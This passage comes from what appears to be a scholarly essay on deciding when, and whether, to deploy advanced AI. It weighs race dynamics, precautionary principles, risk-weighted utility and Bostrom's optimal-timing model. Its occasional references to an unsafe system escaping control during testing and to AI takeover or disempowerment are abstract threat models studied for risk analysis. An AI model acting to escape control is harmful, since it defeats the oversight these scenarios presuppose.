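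AI has elements of both cases. Researchers can study the theory of control, experiment on weaker systems and improve their tests without building anything more capable. They can also build a system and examine it before releasing it, which resembles drilling a single well. But results from a weak system may not carry over to a much stronger one. If a system becomes dangerous only above some level of capability, many years without incident below that level are weak evidence about what happens above it, and Acemoglu and Lensman's falling probabilities would be too optimistic.

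Testing the system may also be dangerous. In the launch example, suppose an unsafe system has a one-in-ten chance of escaping during the test and causing the full loss. Waiting is still worth 74.8 if the loss is 1,000, but only 2.8 if the loss is 10,000, which is barely better than never building the system. A test that is worthwhile when the possible loss is large but bounded can stop being worthwhile as the loss approaches extinction, unless researchers can make the test much safer.

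### What a race does to the value of waiting

The example assumes that the developer can wait without anyone else launching first. Tan (2026) drops that assumption in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The paper uses real-options theory, which treats an investment as something a firm can make now or put off. Firms normally wait longer when a mistake would be expensive. Tan argues that this restraint disappears in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive tasks.

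Two developers compete for a prize *V*, and the first to deploy takes all of it. Deployment costs *I* and is safe with probability *π*. If it isn't safe, each of them suffers a loss *D*, whoever deployed:

- The leader expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*.
- The follower expects −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. A developer prefers leading to following whenever *πV* > *I*, however large *D* is.

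With a prize of 100, an 8% chance of catastrophe, a loss of 2,000 each and a deployment cost of 5, the leader expects −73 and the follower −160. Each would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Doubling the loss to 4,000 lowers the expected payoffs to −233 and −320, but leading is still better by 87.

The option to wait remains valuable to the two developers together. Tan assumes that the chance of safety rises with time spent on research. If ten years of research have brought that chance to 92%, then on his formula another ten would bring it to 99.4%. With the loss back at 2,000, the developers' combined expected payoff is −233 if one of them deploys now and about +69 if both wait another ten years, before discounting. But a developer who waits alone can't secure that gain, because the rival deploys in the meantime. Tan leaves calculating the option's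 value to later research.

A developer who believes that its system is safer than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its system has a 92% chance of being safe and the rival's has a 90% chance, deploying first seems to avoid an expected loss of 40. This advantage grows with *D*, so the developers who worry most about catastrophe may race hardest.

The weak point in Tan's argument is its assumption about what the follower expects the rival to do. The catastrophe cancels out only if the rival will deploy anyway. If the rival would also hold back, waiting is worth 0 and leading is worth −73, so a developer who trusted the rival would wait. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the decision before a race begins, whereas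 his begins with the race under way. The disagreement is largely about whether either side can credibly stop.

Tan thinks that reliable monitoring would help while both developers are far from finishing, since each could see that it had time. Near the end it might make things worse, because a developer who saw that it was about to lose could deploy an unsafe system in desperation. He proposes two changes to the payoffs:

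- **Liability.** A developer would deposit money beforehand and forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate. To match the full social cost, the deposit would have to be 2*D*, which nobody could pay if *D* is the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still discourage some early launches.
- **Sharing the prize.** If the follower received part of the prize, there would be less reason to rush. In the numerical example the follower's share would have to be about 49%, so the winner would keep barely more than half.

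Tan also predicts that a limited disaster wouldn't stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. That seems too strong, since such a disaster might persuade governments to impose the liability or sharing rules he recommends.

### Options that nobody uses well

Option value also gives people a reason to prevent extinction if they are unsure whether humanity's future will be good. Extinction would permanently remove the chance to learn more and change course. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, so its average value is zero. If later generations would recognise a bad future and prevent it, the −100 becomes 0 and survival is worth +50 on average.

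Critics reply that later generations may not use the option well. If they would prevent only one bad future in ten, survival is worth just +5. The worst futures may also be the ones where those in power least want change, as under a stable dictatorship, or where those who suffer have no say. Survival preserves the option to change course only if people keep enough control to use it, and permanent disempowerment would take that control away.

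## Precautionary principles for catastrophic harm

Calculating the value of waiting requires a probability of disaster, and nobody has measured one for advanced AI. Precautionary principles are rules for acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive for them is that regulators left substances like asbestos alone until scientists had established the link with lung disease, often too late to prevent severe damage. Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, reports that versions of the idea appear in at least 14 international documents.

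### One name for several rules

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson identified a structure that all these versions share. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, describe its three parts. A damage condition states what kind of harm matters, a knowledge condition states how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy states what they should then do. Changing any part produces a different rule:

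| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
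| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Potential adverse effects | Effects not fully understood | Don't proceed |
| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | Mere possibility | Take the proposed precaution |
| Martin Peterson's rule (2003) | Any outcome worse than a fixed limit | Any probability above zero | Remove the option from the list |

The Rio version requires very little. A government could ignore a danger because precautions were unpopular and still comply, as long as it never mentioned scientific uncertainty. The World Charter's wording, by contrast, would prohibit the release of any advanced AI system, since nobody fully understands the effects of such a system. Peterson's rule, much like Taleb's argument about ruin, would exclude any technology with even the slightest chance of causing extinction.

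The Wingspread statement came from a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists. It places the burden of proof on the developer. Defenders usually mean that the developer must show safety to some agreed standard, not with the certainty that would make the burden impossible to meet. They also argue that this burden improves knowledge of the risks, because a company has to collect evidence of safety. If the company could sell its product until someone proved it dangerous, it would have a reason not to look for dangers.

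Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of remedy: giving up an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, and repairing the damage afterwards. Repair is a reasonable plan for an oil spill but is no use after extinction, so a precaution against existential catastrophe has to work beforehand.

### Sunstein's paralysis objection

Strong versions of the precautionary principle call for regulation whenever a harm is scientifically possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a rule forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk.

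Sunstein argues that a rule against possible harm applies to both sides of a decision, since regulating can also cause harm. Strict testing of new medicines protects people from bad drugs but delays good ones, and some patients die in the meantime. A ban on nuclear power removes the risk of a reactor accident but increases the use of coal. The expense of a regulation can also cause deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein's example is a proposal to tighten the American limit on arsenic in drinking water at a cost of over $200 million a year. Estimates of the lives it might have saved ranged from six to more than 100 a year. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death ranged from $7 million to $50 million, which would mean between four and about 30 deaths a year from the cost. Sunstein does not endorse any of these figures.

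Sunstein thinks so many people find the principle helpful because they notice only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, trust nature more than technology, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind. Someone who pictures an AI takeover may forget the patients waiting for a cure, and the principle then seems to support only one choice.

His objection is very strong against rules that cover every kind of harm, but weaker against a rule that covers only existential catastrophe, because delayed medicines and expensive water are bounded harms that would not trigger such a rule. The remaining objection is that restraint could itself lead to an existential catastrophe, for example by leaving humanity without the means to stop an engineered pandemic.

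### Sunstein's two narrower principles

Sunstein accepts that some dangers deserve extra caution. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes two principles to replace the strong version of the precautionary principle.

Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. This applies the concept of option value to regulation. A government that let AI run its tax office, for example, could pay for this option by continuing to employ enough trained officials to take the work back.

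The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against worst-case outcomes. Sunstein gives three grounds for it:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss.
- Politicians delay too long when they would have to pay for precautions now and the benefits would arrive in the distant future.
- Some dangers involve uncertainty in Knight's sense, so nobody can put a probability on them.

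The first two arguments for precaution rest on human error. They would not apply to an agency that calculated correctly and ignored elections, and such an agency would reach the same conclusions as Jones or Shulman and Thornley. Only uncertainty gives a reason to depart from expected value itself.

Sunstein also limits both principles. Every option may risk irreversible harm, including regulation, and eliminating the worst case can create more serious problems than it solves. These limits require much of the weighing that many supporters of precaution hoped to avoid.

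### Gardiner's core principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner took another approach in 2006, starting from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive under uncertainty, but it often leads to absurd choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, with one that yields 15 or 5. Under maximin, the first option is better even if the 15 is 99% likely.

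Gardiner therefore borrowed conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and allowed maximin only when all four hold:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The feared outcomes are realistic.

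Buying insurance fits this pattern, and Gardiner thought climate change might too. He expected people to argue about whether the conditions held in a given case, rather than about the rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and holds that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single rule does.

### Do Gardiner's conditions hold for AI?

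Without a reliable probability, an ordinary calculation may have no answer. With a curvature of 2 and 10% growth, Jones's planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. Someone who knew only that the risk was between 0.1% and 20% could not tell whether it was below that cut-off. Even without an exact probability, though, researchers may have good evidence that an untested system is more dangerous than a tested one, and maximin makes no use of that evidence. Gardiner's first condition is a better fit for a system far beyond anything yet built than for a small improvement on an existing one.

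The condition about gains is harder to meet. It is more plausible for people in rich countries, who already live fairly well. In Jones's model with a curvature of 2, even infinite wealth would add little to their welfare. But someone who is poor or terminally ill may care a great deal about what AI could bring, and Jones's planner accepts much more risk if AI lengthens lives. A defender of Gardiner can reply, following the economist Jonathan Aldred, that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. People do accept small risks of death for small gains, but their willingness to risk their own lives doesn't settle whether anyone may risk everyone's.

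Maximin works only if the cautious option guarantees an acceptable outcome. Extinction is unacceptable if any outcome is, and refusing AI leaves the background risk of extinction from nuclear war and pandemics. If that risk is realistic, both options have the same worst outcome and maximin can't rank them, even if one is a hundred times more likely to lead to extinction. A defender could compare only the dangers that the decision affects. That helps only if AI would make no difference to nuclear war or pandemics, and some people want AI partly because they think it would reduce those risks.

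As for realism, the philosopher David Resnik counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, based on, for example, coherence, analogy or precedent. Gradual disempowerment could coherently come about through ordinary competition, and oil states are a partial analogy, but it has no precedent. I think a fair reader could call it realistic without thinking it likely, but would have to apply the same standard to disasters that might follow from refusing AI.

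Together, the conditions support a temporary pause better than permanent refusal. A pause gives up fewer of the gains, so people can more easily regard the loss as small. It also keeps AI available if another danger becomes pressing.

A different worst-case rule could still give different advice. Minimax regret compares each option with the best that people could have done in the same circumstances, and selects the option with the smallest possible shortfall. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that iron acetate might save. The lake's death counts as −12, and the treatment costs 5 because it harms animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment is necessary, unnecessary or useless:

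| | Treatment necessary | Treatment unnecessary | Treatment useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the lake | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for treatment. Minimax regret favours treating the lake, because treatment can be at most 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing can be 7 worse than treatment. The two rules could disagree about AI in the same way, since minimax regret also counts the benefits people would miss by refusing it.

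### Rival catastrophes and Pascal's wager

Manson objected to the version that requires only a possible catastrophe, because someone can imagine any precaution causing a catastrophe of its own. A ban on AI might prevent a takeover, or it might drive the work into secret laboratories and cause one. Critics made the same reply to Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. They answered that there might equally be a God who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe out of fear.

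Turner and Hartzell see a problem with requiring some evidence before the precautionary principle applies. The more evidence it requires, the less often it applies when the science is uncertain, which is when people wanted to use it. They conclude that every attempt to make the principle more precise makes it less plausible.

In 2014, the philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a way to choose the standard of evidence. He starts from the premise that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. He then requires proportionality, which consists of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the precautionary principle must not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest precaution that passes this test. In practice, people set a safety target and then look for the least demanding standard of evidence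 that gives consistent advice.

Suppose the target is to avoid existential catastrophe, and the proposed precaution is a one-year pause in building more capable AI. If the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify action, the principle supports both pausing and not pausing, so Steel would raise the standard. If scientists can describe a credible way for the new systems to escape control, but nobody can describe one for the pause to end in catastrophe, then requiring a credible mechanism consistently favours pausing. If six months would meet the target, efficiency favours the shorter pause.

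Now suppose the pause could credibly backfire because a more reckless developer would use the year to take the lead. The planner then has to demand still stronger evidence or find a better precaution, such as a pause that covers both developers. Steel's method rules out imaginary rival catastrophes quite easily, but credible ones still have to be investigated. Whoever judges which ones are credible will greatly influence the result.

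The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols gave up on a general principle and wrote one for catastrophes alone. Its eight conditions define a catastrophe, state what people must know before they act, and set criteria for a suitable precaution. She added a procedure in which decision-makers gather all available information, assess how likely the harm is in different scenarios, list the possible precautions and how well each would work, and name who is responsible for carrying them out. For AI, this would mean examining a ban for its own dangers before adopting it, so a speculative rival catastrophe would not automatically block action. However, much of the answer then comes from expert judgement rather than the principle.

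### Formal limits on trading safety for other goods

Few defenders of precaution want to sacrifice everything for the tiniest reduction in catastrophic risk, so they need a proviso that lets ordinary benefits count. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves that two natural provisos each conflict with a plausible requirement on good decisions.

One proviso is to ignore small differences in risk. Suppose a planner ignores any increase in extinction risk below 0.1 percentage points, but lets no benefit outweigh a larger increase. A developer offers 20 versions of a system, each slightly more useful than the last and 0.05 points riskier. The planner prefers each version to the one before it. But version 20 is 0.95 points riskier than version 1, so the planner also prefers version 1 to version 20, which makes the preferences circular.

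The other proviso is to accept any risk below a threshold. Judging projects separately can then give a different answer from judging them together, as with the million experiments that each fell below a regulator's cut-off. Stefánsson concludes that the planner would have to evaluate every policy or product that will ever come up together, which nobody can do.

The proofs assume a technical condition and that people accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods. A planner must be able to judge some outcomes more likely than others, but doesn't need exact probabilities. Peterson proved an earlier result of this kind, which Boyer-Kassem disputed in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017). Stefánsson designed his proof to avoid some of the objections.

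Stefánsson concludes only that someone who finds the requirements compelling should stop using the precautionary principle to choose between policies when relative likelihoods are known. Steel told him that he draws the opposite lesson, that the results show which parts of standard decision theory a defender of the principle must reject. A defender could also claim complete ignorance, where the proofs don't apply, but Stefánsson thinks people are almost never that ignorant. The circle seems to me the more damaging result, because a developer could lead a planner who follows the principle from a safe system to a dangerous one in steps that each looked harmless.

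### Risk aversion as another foundation

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two possible grounds for caution about worst cases. The first is that people should decide pessimistically when they can't assign precise probabilities, which is close to Gardiner's reasoning. The second is that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, develops the idea of extra weight into a replacement for the strong precautionary principle. In her theory, called risk-weighted expected utility, the value of a gamble with two outcomes is

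value = *w* + *r*(*p*) × (*b* − *w*)

Here *w* is the utility of the worse outcome, *b* is the utility of the better one, and *p* is the chance of the better one. The function *r* describes a person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the better outcome gets less weight than its probability, and the worse one gets more.

In the launch example, launching now had an expected value of +12. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the good outcome gets a weight of 0.846 instead of 0.92, and launching now is worth −69. Waiting a year for a perfect test is still worth +76.

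This aversion to risk is separate from the diminishing returns in Jones's models, because the outcomes are already measured in utility. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates it with a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can either see 49 for certain or take a gamble with a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 50 to 49, but taking the 49 seems quite reasonable.

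Buchak's theory makes precaution a matter of degree. In Jones's example with infinite consumption, using *p*² lowers the highest acceptable extinction risk from 7.1% to 3.6%. Large enough benefits can still outweigh the danger, which they can't do under maximin. Buchak also thinks caution can be unreasonable. Someone who would much rather be a musician than a lawyer, and has a 98% chance of success in music, shouldn't choose law just to be safe.

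Attitudes to risk matter most in a single gamble whose possible outcomes differ greatly. Over hundreds of small bets, the results average out, so cautious and bold people make nearly the same choices. Extinction can happen only once, so two people who agreed on every probability and every value could still reasonably disagree about AI.

Buchak argues that someone choosing for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown should give worse outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. On climate policy, she concludes that the present generation should accept very costly limits on its activities, even if the chance of disaster is fairly small. Pettigrew supports a milder version with the case of eight roped climbers whose leader can't consult them before a dangerous stretch. The leader knows that three would rather turn back and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

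Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, instead explain the climbers by the common belief that it is wrong to expose others to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without asking how cautious the patient is in general. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't claim that such a duty exists, but if it does, the billions of people who never agreed to the risks of AI have a complaint that doesn't depend on anyone's aversion to risk.

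They also raise a problem about future people, whose attitudes to risk may depend on what is decided now. If a cautious policy led to a bold population and a bold policy led to a cautious one, each policy would be wrong by the standards of the people it produced.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

If lasting misery is possible, extinction is not the worst case, and aversion to the worst case then has a disturbing consequence. Pettigrew demonstrates it with four possible futures, where one unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life:

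| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years for humanity | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A middling future | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% |
| A billion miserable years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

Suppose a charity could lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, making the other futures more likely in proportion. This would raise expected value by about a billion units, since the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. But with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, the weight on the happy future drops from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future now outweighs the happy one, so making extinction more likely counts as an improvement. This takes only moderate risk aversion, the amount the birdwatcher would have if she thought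 seeing 35 species for certain was as good as a 50% chance of seeing 100.

The result depends heavily on how unlikely the happy future is. If the happy future had a 50% probability and the miserable one 0.5%, the ratio would be the same, but the exponent would have to exceed 7 before extinction looked better. This is because raising a probability to a power shrinks a tiny chance far more than a large one. Anyone who thinks humanity has a good chance of a long and happy future can therefore be quite risk-averse and still want humanity to survive.

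Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with adding up happiness across all possible future people, or with judging acts only by their consequences, but he is undecided himself. Plain maximin would prefer certain extinction to any chance of lasting misery. Gardiner's principle avoids this result because it permits maximin only when the guaranteed minimum is acceptable, and extinction is not acceptable.

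Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that someone who fears a miserable future should work on its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. If two actions reduce the chance of misery equally, the one that makes good futures more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They add that people would be unlikely to accept extinction voluntarily, so trying to cause it could make lasting misery more likely.

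A single precaution against AI risks can affect both the chance of extinction and the chance of a miserable form of permanent disempowerment. Slower development might reduce both. Putting all advanced AI under one government's control might prevent a reckless launch, but it could also make a permanent dictatorship easier to establish. Someone who thought such a dictatorship could be worse than extinction would have reason to reject that precaution even if it saved lives in expectation.

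## The irreversible costs of delay

A precaution can cause deaths just by taking time. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. If advanced AI could have cured them, a delay is irreversible for everyone who dies during it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses these deaths to argue against long delays, although Bostrom's earlier work supplied many of the arguments for putting safety first.

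### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery, whereas some critics liken AI development to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease might die on the operating table, but without the operation a small daily risk of death keeps adding up. The disease stands for ordinary mortality. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds superintelligence.

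In his simplest model, people either launch now or never. Without superintelligence they live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

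(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The break-even risk is therefore 97%. If success raised remaining life only to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

These figures give every extra year equal value. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He therefore uses a curved utility function, as Jones did for consumption, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from studies of how people value length of life. The two break-even risks then fall to about 93% and 26%. Longer life also has a strong effect in Jones's model, where halving the death rate greatly raises the acceptable risk.

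Bostrom rejects the view that a life is complete at about 70 and that further years add little, partly because most people dislike the frailty of old age rather than the number of years. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their next year, but weaker evidence about whether they would value another year at age 1,000.

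The benefits also have to reach people. If only one person in ten gained 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the break-even risk would be 77%, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no gain.

The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show whether pausing would be better. Similarly, a patient may be right to choose surgery over no surgery and still do better by waiting for a more skilful surgeon.

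### How long to wait

A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, compares the risk that builds up during a delay with the one-time risk of launching. The rule is to wait as long as the proportional increase in the chance of success from another year of safety work exceeds that year's background risk.

Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety work cuts that risk by a fifth each year:

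| Years of waiting | AI risk | Chance of success | Proportional gain from the last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 12.8% | 87.2% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 89.8% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 8.2% | 91.8% | 2.3% |

Bostrom sets the background risk of dying at 1 in 40, or 2.5%, a year because people have 40 years left on average. The benefit of waiting exceeds that risk in the third year but not in the fourth, so the best time to launch is after about three years.

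Bostrom's full formula also counts the life people enjoy while they wait and the deaths that continue after a successful launch:

wait = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln(*p* × (*m* + *r*) ÷ (*m* − *n*))

Here *p* is the initial AI risk, *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m* and *n* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is zero or negative, people should launch at once. The example comes out at 3.2 years. Other starting points give very different waits:

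| Initial AI risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful. If safety work progresses quickly, most of the danger is soon gone, and if it progresses very slowly, there is little reason to wait. The best option in this model can therefore still be extremely dangerous. For example, if a launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone and that risk falls by only 1% a year, the best option is to launch immediately.

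Bostrom's refinements change the waits but don't make them very long. In the example, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the wait from 3.2 to 3.7 years, because the distant centuries that success would bring count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 1.5 years. Adding the curvature of 0.26 raises it to about 2.7 years.

The assumed death rate matters more. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. That is 0.76% of the world's population, less than a third of the 2.5% Bostrom assumes. His model also keeps the death rate constant, whereas most people now alive will die in old age, decades from now. With an annual death rate of 0.76%, the best wait in the example is about eight years instead of three. It would be slightly shorter if the model included the rise in people's death rate as they age.

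Delay would also do less harm if ordinary medicine made progress against ageing. If people could expect to live another 200 years without superintelligence, the formula would give a wait of almost 11 years. Bostrom accepts this point but expects such medicine to arrive slowly, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach the whole world.

### A short pause before deployment

Safety work will probably proceed unevenly. Researchers can learn only so much from weaker systems, but once AGI exists they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, perhaps another year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

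Suppose a finished system has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and three more months of work would halve that risk. The chance of success would rise from 80% to 90%, a proportional gain of 12.5%, while about 0.6% of people would die at Bostrom's rate of 2.5% a year, so the pause is clearly worthwhile. If the remaining risk then falls by only a tenth a year, another year would raise the chance of success from 90% to 91%. That proportional gain of 1.1% is less than the 2.5% of people who would die that year, so the pause should end after the first three months.

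In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, it would often be best to get there faster. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and his reason is that time is more useful once the system exists.

Another version adds safety tests. The system's initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. These tests can identify a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help, because people can launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures.

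Bostrom doesn't present any of this as a policy recommendation. He considers only the interests of people now alive, and he leaves out what he calls arcane questions, such as whether digital minds have moral status. He also treats the launch date as something people can simply choose, when in practice an attempt to pause could go wrong:

- People might pause too early, decide it was pointless, and refuse to pause later when it would help.
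- A national pause might exempt the military or move the work to less careful countries.
- Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances abruptly when it ends.
- A world authority strong enough to enforce a pause might become totalitarian, or might never lift it.

He worries less about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any current lead is only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses that come out best in his models.

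### Whose loss counts

The best wait under the timing rule can change greatly if the goal is humanity's survival rather than the survival of each person now alive. Births can make up for individual deaths, so the background risk becomes the chance that humanity ends for some reason other than AI. With an illustrative risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait in the example is about 17 years instead of three, because the seventeenth year of safety work raises the chance of success by 0.11% and the eighteenth would raise it by only 0.09%.

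| Launch | AI risk | Average person now alive survives to a safe launch | Humanity survives to a safe launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| After 3 years | 10.2% | 83% | 89% |
| After 17 years | 0.5% | 65% | 98% |

The middle column uses Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year. Two planners could agree on the danger of AI and the speed of safety work and still choose launch dates 14 years apart. Slower safety progress widens the gap. If the AI risk fell by only 5% a year, the first planner would launch immediately and the second would wait about 46 years.

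Bostrom took the second planner's view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which he now describes as showing that even very long delays can be best on an impersonal view if they lower existential risk. If humanity could last a billion years, a one-year delay would lose about a billionth of that future, while one percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth of it in expectation. Reducing the risk by one point could therefore be worth a delay of up to 10 million years, provided humanity were safe in the meantime. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting would cancel out the gain.

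People can favour a longer wait without accepting the whole impersonal view. In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader gave the example of people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. They would be willing to wait about 11 years, by which time the AI risk would have fallen below 2%. Even someone who expects that only 20 billion more people will ever be born (the low projection Thorstad cites), but counts them equally with the living, would wait about 13 years.

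People now alive also differ in how long they should want to wait. A healthy 20-year-old's yearly chance of dying is about 0.07%. If it stayed that low, the timing rule would give a wait of about 19 years on self-interest alone. The chance rises with age, so the actual wait is somewhat shorter. Someone with five years to live has a yearly chance of dying of around 20% and should want to launch at once. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have the most to gain from an early launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster. But a single launch date applies to everyone, so a date chosen for the dying exposes the young to a risk they have good reason to refuse.

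Public arguments about AI seem to depend more on predictions than on whose loss counts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs. The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both regarded extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about whether people could recover from a failure. In the example, they would be disagreeing about the 20% risk and how fast it falls. However, speakers often didn't state their values, so the language models had to infer them.

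### AI as protection against other catastrophes

Extinction could also come from a danger that AI would have prevented. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could help governments avoid war and counter new biological weapons. He expects the risk from technologies other than AI to grow. Systems just short of AGI might increase that risk by spreading knowledge of how to make weapons, so a pause at that stage could be dangerous.

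This gives even the impersonal planner a reason to hurry. The example already assumes that a safe AI would remove all other extinction risk, which it sets at 0.1% a year. If AI removed only half of that risk, a year's delay would lose less protection and the best wait would rise from 17 years to about 20. If the background risk were 1% a year and AI removed all of it, the best wait would be about seven years.

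The impersonal planner would launch after three years only if the background risk were about 2.5% a year, which means a 92% chance of extinction within a century without AI. Few people who worry about pandemics and nuclear war think the danger is that high. Governments could also make waiting safer by reducing the background risk directly, for instance with the pandemic defences that Shulman and Thornley propose.

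AI's potential to protect humanity from other threats is a much stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a delay. If those threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk, whereas a permanent ban leaves people exposed for as long as humanity lasts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reports this figure but believes the actual risk is well into double digits. Someone who accepted both Aaronson's limit and Häggström's estimate would still want to wait.

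### Consent to the operation

A surgeon normally needs the patient's permission. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. He contrasts this driver, who asks the passengers first, with Sam Altman, the head of the AI developer OpenAI, who had not asked the world's eight billion people before preparing to release a new model. The taxi analogy understates what AI might offer, since a cure for a fatal disease is worth far more than five minutes, but a larger benefit would not mean that people had consented to the risk.

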